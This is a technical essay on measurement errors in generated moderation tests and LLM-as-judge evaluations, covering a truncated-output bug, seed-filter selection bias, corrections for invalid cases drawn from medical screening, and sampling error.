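The generated items, like the judge, can be faulty without anyone noticing. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an experiment in which the generated items were broken and every statistical check made the false result look more convincing.

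Ballı wanted to measure how well language models pick the true answer from a pair. For the Turkish items, DeepSeek wrote a true and a false answer about a short text. The English items came from an existing test set. Three models (DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM) acted as judges.

GLM picked the right answer in about 96% of the English pairs but only 64% of the Turkish ones. The 32-point gap looked like a weakness in Turkish. It had appeared in a first run with 50 items and remained with 500, where the margin of error was about four points. Ballı found a plausible explanation, which was that GLM's developers had trained an earlier version mainly on Chinese and English.

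In a controlled experiment, GLM's accuracy on the Turkish items rose from 61% to 100% when Gemini, rather than DeepSeek, wrote them. This seemed to refine the earlier finding. Ballı concluded that the problem was how GLM handled DeepSeek's text, and planned to make this the paper's main result.

Ballı then read the items and found that none of DeepSeek's false answers were usable. Most (81%) were polite openings such as "Of course", cut off after a few words. Another 12.2% repeated the true answer word for word, so no judge could have chosen correctly between the two. The rest were fragments.

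The cause was a setting that limited each output to five tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. Five tokens are enough for a judge that answers "A" or "B", but the limit also applied when DeepSeek wrote the answers. Gemini's answers came through separate code that didn't have this limit. After Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens, 98.8% of DeepSeek's items were usable and GLM chose correctly every time in a run of 80.

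A vote among the three judges would have hidden the fault, because the majority picked the true answer 96.2% of the time on the broken items.

The fault also distorted the measurement of a real effect. Ballı had tested whether each judge chose an answer more often when it had a bullet point in front of it. DeepSeek usually chose the plain version when the answers were one or two words long, but chose the bulleted version 81% of the time when they were longer than 15 words. Because the limit had shortened the answers, the original measurement showed the opposite of DeepSeek's tendency on longer text.

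### What a string comparison can verify

Ballı argues that this kind of fault is much easier to find when a fixed rule makes the items. To show this, Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences and set it to skip some at random. It skipped 20. A simple comparison of each original sentence with the program's output identified all 20 and passed the other 30, without a language model or a human reader.

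The demonstration slightly favours fixed rules, because an unchanged sentence is the easiest fault to find by comparison with the original. An automatic word count would also have exposed the original fault, since the broken answers averaged 2.1 words and the repaired ones 20. But someone has to think of counting words, whereas anyone who alters a sentence by a fixed rule already has the original sentence to compare it with.

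Many moderation tests alter text by fixed rules, so their testers can use this check to avoid an error that is easy to overlook. An unaltered case lowers the error finding rate (EFR). It doesn't cause a false alarm, because the text is still toxic. Suppose 20 of 50 cases are unaltered and the system misses 15 of the other 30. The system flagged all the seeds before the test, so it will probably flag the 20 unaltered cases again. The test then reports an EFR of 30%, although the system missed half of the altered cases.

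The comparison shows that the text was changed. If the tester also applies the rule a second time and gets the same text, that shows the program followed the rule. Neither check can show that the text is still toxic. "[group] are [disguised insult]" and "[group] are [ordinary word]" both differ from "[group] are [insult]", so both pass.

For items without such a check, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each source before calculating anything. The number comes from a short formula. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, the chance that $n$ random items are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. To have a probability $C$ of seeing at least one faulty item, the tester needs

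$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To be 99% certain of seeing at least one faulty item, a tester has to read 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if an alteration spoils only 5% of the seeds. Finding one spoiled case still doesn't show what share are spoiled. So the advice works well for a program that has broken down, but an alteration that occasionally removes the toxicity needs the larger human checks described earlier.

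Ballı acknowledges that the evidence is limited to one project with one fault. Ballı also never read through the English test set, trusting it because of its reputation.

### Could the judge do the moderating?

Using a model to check moderation tests is open to an obvious objection. The judge's verdict is poor evidence that the system under test was wrong unless the judge recognises disguised abuse better than that system does. But if it does, the platform should use the judge to moderate posts.

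The objection depends on both models having the same information. A moderation service receives only the post, but a tester can also give the judge model the seed sentence. If the judge has "[group] are [insult]" beside the altered sentence, it doesn't have to work out what a strange word was meant to be.

Judges given a reference text have agreed closely with annotators in tests. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where the judge received a summary of the expected unsafe answer, it agreed with each of two annotators on 95% to 96% of 100 examples, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) gave its judge the original harmful request and reports a kappa of 0.86 between the judge and one annotator on 185 responses. Neither result includes a comparison with the same judge without the reference, so we can't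 tell how much the reference helped.

The seed can also mislead the judge, which may then detect the insult in a sentence that no ordinary reader would understand, as DUO's annotators may have done. A tester could ask the judge for one verdict with the seed and one without. If the judge labels the case toxic only with the seed, a person should review the case.

A tester can also use a judging model that would be too expensive or too slow for the platform. If a verdict cost one cent, judging 500 million posts a day would cost $5 million a day, while judging the 22,071 clips of the audio test once would cost about $221. The judge can also take a minute over each case in a test, which would be too slow for live chat. Even if a platform could afford the judge, the test would still show how much the cheaper product misses.

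A larger model isn't necessarily accurate on these cases, but it can still be a useful judge if its error rate is known. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) have people label a small sample, use it to measure how often the judge is wrong, and allow for those errors when the judge labels a much larger set. In some of their experiments, a judge with 8 billion parameters checked toxicity classifiers with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters on online comments and the HateOffensive tweets.

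The same arithmetic can estimate the share of valid test cases. Let $t$ be the share of toxic cases that the judge calls toxic, $f$ the share of harmless cases that it calls toxic, and $s$ the share of all cases that it calls toxic. The share of valid cases is then

$$v = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

If $t$ is 90%, $f$ is 30% and the judge calls 84% of the cases toxic, then $v$ is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the tester knows $t$ and $f$. If people label 100 cases and find only ten harmless ones, $f$ is estimated from only those ten. If the judge had called five of them toxic instead of three, the estimate would have been 85%. Feng and colleagues find that their method beats using the human labels alone only when the judge is good enough.

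The rates also have to come from the same kind of case. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy on responses to plain requests was 45% for one language model and 58% for another. A moderation tester would therefore need separate rates for each alteration. The correction also applies only to the total and can't identify which cases are invalid. (If the judge and the system tend to make the same mistakes, that causes further trouble.)

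Finally, the tester can ask the judge an easier question than the one the moderation service has to answer. The service has to decide whether a post breaks any of its rules, while the judge only has to decide whether the altered sentence still insults the group that the seed insulted.

Some evidence suggests that the wording of the question affects how well a judge model agrees with people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) mentions an earlier mental health study in which judges agreed very little with people, and suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may have been the cause. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports that converting a judge's separate scores into comparisons between two replies made it agree much more closely with experts in some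 set-ups, but not all. Both papers deal with the quality or safety of responses, so their findings apply only indirectly to asking a model whether a sentence is still an insult.

Asking the judge only whether the alteration changed anything important is easier, but it doesn't catch labelling errors in the dataset. If the dataset wrongly labels a harmless sentence as toxic, the judge can correctly answer that nothing important changed, and the test case will still be harmless.

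## How the filter's mistakes shape the test set

A seed filter can remove a mislabelled sentence before anyone alters it. It can also drop a toxic sentence it doesn't recognise, or keep a harmless one because of a single word. Both mistakes change the test set, and the error finding rate doesn't show either.

### Four kinds of seed

Whatever its label, every seed is either toxic or harmless, and the filter either keeps it or drops it:

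| | Filter says toxic (kept) | Filter says non-toxic (dropped) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed is toxic | a sound seed | a toxic case lost from the test |
| Seed is harmless | a likely false alarm | a labelling error removed |

A filter tends to drop the toxic seeds that are hard to classify. Most classifiers recognise "[group] are [insult]" as toxic, but many have trouble with a stereotype put in polite words.

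A single keyword can keep a harmless seed in the test. Suppose an annotator has mislabelled "They shouted [slur] at my grandmother outside the shop" as toxic. The filter also classifies the sentence as toxic because of the slur, so it stays in the test. The tester then disguises the slur, and the system under test no longer recognises it and lets the sentence through. That decision is correct, because the sentence is a complaint about abuse, but the test reports an error. If the system serves as its own filter, as in the MTTM experiments, its actual mistake was flagging the undisguised sentence, which the test counted as correct.

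### How a 25% miss rate becomes 17.6%

Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 toxic seeds, 700 with explicit hate and 300 with implicit hate. The filter keeps 95% of the explicit seeds and 40% of the implicit ones. After the alteration, the system misses 10% of the explicit cases and 60% of the implicit ones.

| | Seeds | Misses without a filter | Seeds kept | Expected misses among kept seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
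| Explicit | 700 | 70 | 665 | 66.5 |
| Implicit | 300 | 180 | 120 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 785 | 138.5 |

The true miss rate is 250 in 1,000, or 25%. The filtered test reports

$$\frac{138.5}{785} \approx 17.6\%$$

The system is the same in both calculations. The rate falls because the filter has cut the share of implicit examples in the test from 30% to about 15%.

The filter can also reverse a comparison between products. Suppose a rival misses 15% of the explicit cases and 40% of the implicit ones. Its true miss rate is 22.5%, which is better than the first product's 25%, but on the filtered test its miss rate is 18.8%, which looks worse than the first product's 17.6%. Catching implicit hate has little effect on the rival's score because the filter removed most of the implicit seeds.

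The filter can also make the reported miss rate too high. Disguising slurs changes only the sentences that contain them, so it may cause misses mostly among explicit seeds. If the system missed 60% of the altered explicit cases and 30% of the implicit ones, the true miss rate would be 51% and the filtered test would report about 55%. Hartmann and colleagues' audit found that every service had more trouble with implicit hate than explicit hate in ordinary posts, but disguising the words could change that order.

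Harmless seeds raise the reported error rate. If the filter in the first example also kept 77 harmless seeds, and the system correctly let them all through, the test would report 215.5 errors in 862 cases. That rate is exactly 25%, but only by coincidence. More than a third of the reported errors would be false alarms, and the test would leave out 111.5 real misses.

### When the filter and the system make the same mistakes

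The example assumes that the 120 implicit seeds the filter keeps are no easier for the system than the 180 it drops. In practice, some implicit sentences are easier than others for almost any classifier. Suppose the system misses 45% of the kept implicit seeds and would have missed 70% of the dropped ones. It still misses 60% of all 300 implicit seeds, but the reported rate falls from 17.6% to 15.4%. In the extreme case, where the system would have missed every seed the filter dropped, explicit or implicit, the reported rate would be 4.5%.

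Using a filter from a different company may not avoid this overlap, because two companies can train on the same public datasets and learn the same quirks. In one hate speech dataset that Hartmann and colleagues describe, 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author. They also report that researchers often treat Perspective API's scores as a kind of ground truth. A classifier trained on those scores would inherit Perspective's mistakes, even if a different company sold it.

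Large language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models tended to share wrong answers even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

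These percentages don't apply directly to moderation, where there are only two possible verdicts. Two classifiers that are both wrong about a post always give the same wrong answer, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong about the same posts.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that can show this. If two models are right on shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the items and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a share

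$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

An earlier measure, error consistency, compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Error consistency is 0 when the overlap is no greater than chance and 1 when the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers. For two-way verdicts without probabilities, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency.

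In the first worked example, the filter is right about 78.5% of the seeds and the system about 75% of the cases. Chance would make them both right or both wrong on 64.25%, but the actual share is 75.8%, so $k$ is about 0.32. They overlap this much even though their mistakes are unrelated within each group, because both find implicit hate harder. The bias follows from the same numbers. If every seed is toxic and produces one valid test case, and $q$ is the kept share, then

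$$\text{true miss rate} - \text{reported miss rate} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{2q}$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.1155/1.57, or about 7.4 percentage points, the gap between 25% and 17.6%. Using a filter from another vendor removes the bias only if it reduces the overlap to the level expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this is becoming less likely. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with the models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the adjustment for chance. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues tested moderation, so the overlap between two toxicity classifiers could be quite different.

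### Implicit hate, reclaimed words and dialect

Studies have found that toxicity classifiers make several of the same mistakes across products and training data. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A filter that relies on such words keeps harmless posts that name a group and drops hateful posts that only hint at one.

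Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that both mistakes come from judging a message by its wording when its harm depends on what it does. (Two of the three work for a company that sells online safety products.) They cite HateCheck results for two research models and two commercial services, tested on harmless sentences in which people reclaim a slur. Each system was right about only 18% to 40% of these sentences, so each wrongly flagged at least 60%, and any two must have made the same mistake on at least 20%. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so the difficulty was specific to slurs.

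Dialect causes a similar problem. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found that all of them showed racial bias despite their different training data.

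Removing mislabelled seeds is one of the best reasons to use a filter, but a filter does this less well when it shares the annotators' biases. Sap and colleagues traced part of classifiers' bias against African American English to the annotators. A hurried annotator may label a friendly tweet in that dialect as toxic, and a classifier trained on such labels will tend to agree and keep the seed. If a filter wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary harmless posts, it would keep about 5 of 100 harmless seeds mislabelled as toxic, provided the labelling errors were unrelated to its own. If the 100 seeds were harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs, and the filter did as well on them as the best model in the HateCheck results, it would keep about 60.

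Newer classifiers may reduce these mistakes without removing them. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five openly available systems could separate harmful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a list of keywords to two recent multilingual models built for moderation. They did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so using a better model to filter seeds in those two languages would help little.

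### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for decades over a similar selection problem. To evaluate a new test for a disease, a laboratory often has to compare it with an older test that also makes mistakes. In discrepant analysis, the laboratory uses a third, better test to recheck only the samples on which the first two disagree, then corrects the older test's results to match. It assumes both tests are right wherever they agree.

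The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works through an example in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests. Of 220 people, 51 have a disease, and the new test detects 44 of them, or 86.3%. The older test also misses six of the seven people the new test misses. The two tests disagree about nine people, and a third test settles those nine results. In the corrected table, the new test detects 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8%, and the six patients whom both tests missed count as healthy.

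The FDA tells manufacturers not to calculate accuracy from a table corrected in this way and points out that settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would also make the new test look better. Hadgu (2000) rejects the practice in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) are more cautious in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showing that the corrected figure is always higher than the uncorrected one but not always further from the truth, because the older test's errors usually make the uncorrected figure too low. They also call it highly questionable, in most cases, to assume that the two tests err independently.

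A filtered moderation test reports an error when the filter and the system disagree, with the filter calling the seed toxic and the system calling the altered case non-toxic. People who check the reported errors can find the false alarms, but not the toxic sentences that both the filter and the system failed to recognise. Those sentences correspond to the six patients. The first worked example has 111.5 of them, nearly as many as the 138.5 misses that the test reports.

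The FDA also describes studies that include only very healthy and severely ill people. Leaving out the people in between, who are harder to diagnose, makes the test look better than it is in ordinary use. A filter that drops implicit hate has much the same effect.

### Selecting test images by a noisy score

The second precedent comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues built a new test set to match ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. To try to make the new photographs as easy to recognise as the originals, the researchers asked about ten people per candidate whether the label fitted, and selected photographs so that the rates of agreement matched those of the originals.

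Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this selection caused much of the drop. A score from ten people depends partly on luck. The candidates were mostly worse than the original photographs, so a candidate with a high score was more likely than an original to have been lucky. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping every coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads each time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, and the only way to distinguish them by flipping is to flip them again.

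They therefore collected new ratings from 40 people per photograph. The new photographs had scored slightly higher than the ImageNet ones in the original ratings (73% against 71%), but they scored lower in the new ratings (80.7% against 85.2%). Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

The error made the new ImageNet test harder than intended, whereas a toxicity filter usually makes a test easier. But noisy selection can mislead moderation testers too, even when people do the filtering. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of calling a borderline post toxic. If three readers judge 1,000 such posts, all three will call about 125 of them toxic. Those 125 would pass a rule that requires a unanimous vote, and they would look as clear-cut as "[group] are [insult]". A fourth reader would call only about half of them toxic. The tester can't learn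 this from the three votes that selected the posts, so new readers need to check them.

### Combining several filters

A tester can use several filters, but the result depends heavily on how they are combined. The table uses the same 1,000 toxic seeds and the same accuracy for every filter as before, and assumes that the filters' mistakes are unrelated within each group.

| Rule for keeping a seed | Toxic seeds kept | Reported miss rate |
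|---|---|---|
| Two filters, both flag it | 680 | 13.5% |
| Three filters, at least two flag it | 801 | 16.6% |
| One filter flags it | 785 | 17.6% |
| Two filters, at least one flags it | 890 | 20.8% |
| Three filters, at least one flags it | 935 | 22.6% |
| No filter | 1,000 | 25.0% |

A majority vote is less accurate than a single filter. Each filter recognises only 40% of the implicit seeds, so most votes on them are wrong, and the share kept falls to about 35%. Keeping a seed when any filter flags it retains far more toxic seeds, but also more harmless ones. If each of three filters wrongly flagged 60% of reclaimed slurs, independently of the others, about 94% would stay in the test.

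The gains in the table also shrink as the filters' mistakes overlap more. A second filter that makes the same mistakes as the first adds nothing, and Goel and colleagues warn that growing similarity between models could undermine juries of several models. A tester should therefore run the candidate filters on a few hundred posts that people have carefully labelled, and choose filters that fail on different posts. Picking filters from different vendors is not a reliable way to do this, as the matching answers from Google's and Writer's models show.

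### Reading a sample of the discards

A tester can measure the loss directly by having people read some of the seeds that the filter dropped. The FDA asks for the equivalent in medicine, where a laboratory that wants unbiased figures must check at least some of the samples on which the tests agree.

Hawkins and colleagues show how checking a small sample can produce a precise estimate. In their invented example, 3,000 samples are sorted into four groups by whether a new test and an older one came out positive. The laboratory then runs a perfect test on 200 random samples from each group and scales the results to the group's full size. Measured against the older test, the new one seemed to detect 90% of cases, but the estimate from the scaled results is 95.6%. This method takes 800 runs of the perfect test, while evaluating the new test directly against the perfect one would take about 1,450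 for the same precision.

In the moderation example, suppose the filter dropped 250 seeds, of which 215 are toxic and 35 are harmless sentences with the wrong label. The tester draws 100 of the 250 at random and has people label them. About 86 turn out to be toxic. The tester alters those 86 and sends them to the system, which misses about 45. Scaled up to all 250 dropped seeds, that makes 215 toxic seeds and 112.5 misses. Adding the results for the kept seeds gives

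$$\frac{138.5 + 112.5}{785 + 215} \approx 25.1\%$$

If people read 100 sentences, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The calculation treats all the kept seeds as toxic, so people should also read a sample of those. The kept and dropped seeds should be mixed together so that nobody can guess which ones the filter kept.

The readers may share the filter's mistakes, and they will disagree about some seeds, as annotators generally do. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Testers who know a seed's likely dialect should tell the readers.

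### Results with and without the filter

A tester can run every seed and report the results both with and without the filter, which requires no human labels. The FDA suggests something similar for medical tests that sometimes give an unclear result. A laboratory can calculate the accuracy twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative, instead of discarding them. The FDA also asks for the number of samples discarded. A moderation tester could likewise report how many seeds the filter removed for each dataset, language and kind of hate, which would show where it removed the most.

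The true miss rate often lies between the rates measured with and without a filter. Suppose a test uses 1,000 toxic seeds plus 100 harmless ones mislabelled as toxic, and the system correctly allows all 100 after they are altered. Without a filter, the measured miss rate is 31.8%, which is too high because those 100 are counted as misses. With a filter that keeps only 20 of the 100, the measured rate is 19.7%, which is too low because the filter also removes implicitly toxic seeds.

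But if the harmless seeds are full of slurs and the filter keeps 80 of them, the filtered test gives 25.3%. Both results are then above the true 25%, so they can't be read as lower and upper limits. The tester can check for this by having people read some of the kept seeds.

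## What a reported error rate measures

The error finding rate (EFR) counts as an error every test case that the system lets through, including harmless ones. A tester who knows roughly how many cases are harmless can correct the rate for them.

### The correction for invalid cases

Let $v$ be the share of test cases that are valid, $m$ the system's miss rate on those cases, and $s$ the share of the harmless cases that it lets through. The reported errors are a mixture of real misses and false alarms:

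$$\text{EFR} = v \times m + (1-v) \times s$$

Solving for the miss rate gives

$$m = \frac{\text{EFR} - (1-v) \times s}{v}$$

Suppose 90% of the cases are valid and the system lets 95% of the harmless ones through. The harmless cases then add 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5 percentage points, to the EFR. If the test reports an EFR of 30%, the miss rate is

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.095}{0.90} \approx 22.8\%$$

and about 32% of the reported errors are false alarms. If it reports 10%, the miss rate is only 0.6%, and 95% of the reported errors are false alarms.

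Testers seldom know $v$ this precisely, because the published checks give average ratings instead of a share of valid cases. The table shows how much the miss rate depends on it, with $s$ fixed at 95%:

| Reported EFR | Miss rate if 85% are valid | If 90% are valid | If 95% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | impossible | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 78.3% | 79.2% |

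If 15% of the cases were harmless and the system let 95% of them through, those cases alone would produce an EFR of 14.25%. An EFR of 10% would then require a negative miss rate on the remaining cases, which is impossible, so at least one of the 15% and 95% figures must be wrong.

High rates withstand the oracle's mistakes much better than low ones. The gap between the miss rate and the EFR is

$$m - \text{EFR} = \frac{(1-v)(\text{EFR} - s)}{v}$$

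which is small when the system lets toxic and harmless cases through at similar rates. At an EFR of 100%, the miss rate is 100% for any $v$ above zero. Some of the reported errors are still false alarms, and if no case is valid, as some people might argue about mirrored images, there is no miss rate to measure.

In Wang and colleagues' MTTM tests, Perspective API flagged every case produced by one alteration. For the other alterations, its EFR on abuse ranged from 19.4% to 83.9%. If 90% of the cases at each end of that range were valid and $s$ was 95%, the miss rates would be 11.0% and 82.7%. This correction increases the ratio of the higher rate to the lower one from about four to more than seven.

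A tester can avoid guessing $s$ by having people read two samples, one of the reported errors and one of the flagged cases. Suppose a system lets through 240 of 800 cases. People read 100 of those 240 and judge 68 toxic, then read 100 of the 560 flagged cases and judge 99 toxic. That makes about 163 real misses and 554 toxic cases caught, so

$$m = \frac{163}{163 + 554} \approx 22.7\%$$

If the 800 cases come from 800 different seeds, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points either way. The figure covers only seeds that the filter kept, so the earlier bounds on the overall miss rate are still needed.

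### Low rates after retraining

Low error rates are hardest to interpret when the model has been retrained on the generated cases. In the MTTM experiments, retraining cut a research model's EFRs from 12.0–81.4% to 0.0–5.9%. If $v$ were 90% and $s$ 95%, no EFR could be below 9.5%, so the retrained model's EFRs are inconsistent with those values.

One explanation is that more of the cases were valid. Since the harmless cases can't account for more than the whole EFR,

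$$1 - v \le \frac{\text{EFR}}{s}$$

If $s$ was still 95%, an EFR of 5.9% means that at most 6.2% of the cases were harmless. The EFR could also be low because the retrained model had learned to flag harmless sentences that look altered, which would lower $s$. For two alterations the EFR was 0.0%, so either all of those cases were valid or the model flagged every harmless one.

An invented example shows how the second explanation could mislead a tester. In a test where 90% of the cases are valid, meaning toxic, and the rest are harmless, two retrained models each miss 5% of the toxic cases. One model lets through 95% of the harmless cases, which gives it an EFR of 14%, while the other lets through only 10% of them and has an EFR of 5.5%. The second model scores much better on the test, but it would remove nine out of ten harmless posts of this kind.

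Sending MTTM's retrained model harmless sentences altered in the same ways would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

### The same equation in medical screening

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they survey a disease with an imperfect test. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives from the same kind of mixture. Let $\theta$ be the share of people who are ill, and $p$ the share who test positive. The test's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of healthy people who test negative. Then

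$$p = \theta \times Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If 30% of a town is ill and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, 48% of the people test positive (27% who are ill and 21% who are not). Putting 48% into the formula recovers the 30%.

For a moderation test, "ill" becomes "toxic" and "positive" becomes "flagged". The share of valid cases $v$ replaces $\theta$, the system's sensitivity is $1-m$, and its specificity is $s$. Substituting these gives the EFR equation. The epidemiologist uses the test's known accuracy to estimate how many people are ill, while the moderation tester needs to know how many cases are toxic to work out how accurate the system is.

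The two corrections also divide by different numbers. Rogan and Gladen's correction divides by Youden's $J$, $Se + Sp - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a coin flip. When $J$ is 0.44, dividing by it more than doubles any error in the numerator. The correction for invalid cases divides by $v$, which enlarges an error by only a ninth when $v$ is 0.90.

A tester who estimates $v$ with a model judge needs both corrections. The earlier formula for the share of valid cases, based on how often the judge calls toxic and harmless cases toxic, is the Rogan-Gladen estimate written with different symbols. Any error in that estimate carries over into the miss rate.

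### Combining many model verdicts with a few human labels

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 adapt this correction to language models that grade other models' answers. The same methods could estimate the share of valid test cases if the grading model judged whether a text is toxic instead of whether an answer is correct.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a small human-labelled calibration sample to correct an LLM judge's verdicts on a much larger test set. Their confidence interval accounts for random variation in both sets. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

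The method can still need about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited model verdicts. This figure assumes a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% that marks 30% of the items as correct.

A tester could instead ignore the judge and calculate the share directly from the human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If it is right about a share $a$ of both the correct and the incorrect items, and the calibration sample is large, the corrected estimate varies less than the human-only one when the true share lies within

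$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4(2a-1)^2}}$$

If the judge's accuracy $a$ is below about 85%, no true share satisfies this condition. When 90% of the cases in a moderation test are valid, $a$ has to be about 93%, so a tester whose judge is right 90% of the time would do better to use the human labels alone. None of seven recent judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval set.

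The method assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the calibration sample and the test set, but the share of toxic cases can differ between the two. A tester could add harmless cases to the calibration sample to measure specificity more precisely, as long as the added cases resemble the harmless ones in the test set.

Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the sample people label has the same mix of cases as the full set, apart from chance differences. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen test cases and find 88 toxic. The judge labels 82 of the same 100 as toxic, but 84% of the full set. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly too few toxic cases, so the method raises the estimate from 88% to 90%. A later version, PPI++, makes the same assumption but adjusts less when the judge is weak, so the estimate stays closer to the human labels.

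*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measures the error that results when the mixes differ. Its own method, which uses the judge's numerical scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, needed far fewer labels than the Rogan-Gladen correction. But its estimate was 14 percentage points too low when 30% of the calibration items were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than one point on average.

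Comparisons between models are even riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when Fiedler corrected two judges' verdicts using the same error rates for both models, the better model appeared to be 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

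The judges were much worse at grading the better model's answers, with a $J$ of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for the other model's. With PPI++ and a separate calibration sample for each model, the better model correctly came out ahead, but its estimated lead was 13 to 15 points. This is another reason for moderation testers to measure a judge's error rates separately for each alteration. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when $J$ is low or differs between them.

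### Sampling error

A test with a perfect oracle would still depend on which sentences the tester happened to choose. OASIS seems to have used 50 cases per rate, and many of its rates are 100%. If the true rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of 50 errors in 50 cases is $p^{50}$. The usual 95% interval begins where this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p^{50} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 92.9\%$$

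If a test finds 50 errors in 50 cases, the true error rate could still be as low as about 93%. By the same calculation, if it finds no errors in 50 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Rates in the middle are less certain. With 25 errors in 50 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

Cases that share a seed are not independent. If a system barely recognises a certain insult, almost any alteration may get it through, so 20 alterations can produce 20 errors with a single cause. The number of generated cases can therefore make a test look much more precise than it is. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* reports 22,071 clips. Its seed counts for individual products add up to 1,051, and 22,071 is exactly 21 times that, so the researchers probably made 21 clips from each seed for each product. They may also have calculated the total from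 the listed counts, some of which look wrong. If products for the same language were tested with the same original recordings, the clips come from at most 500 originals.

A standard formula from survey research shows how much this matters. If $n$ seeds each produce $k$ cases, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the results from one seed resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results, the cases are worth about

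$$\frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 seeds, 21 cases per seed and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the 1,050 cases are worth about 150. The margin of error around an EFR of 50% is then about eight percentage points instead of three.

Cases can share other material too. DUO's seeds share keywords, so a system that fails on one keyword may fail on many seeds. MTTM adds harmless sentences to its seeds, and Wang and colleagues drew these from only ten per dataset. A different ten might have given a noticeably different EFR.

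The tester can get a more realistic interval with the bootstrap, a method that Fiedler also uses. A program draws seeds at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the list contains. It keeps all the cases made from each seed it draws, recalculates the EFR, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If many cases share keywords or added sentences, the program should resample those as well.

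### The highest of many rates

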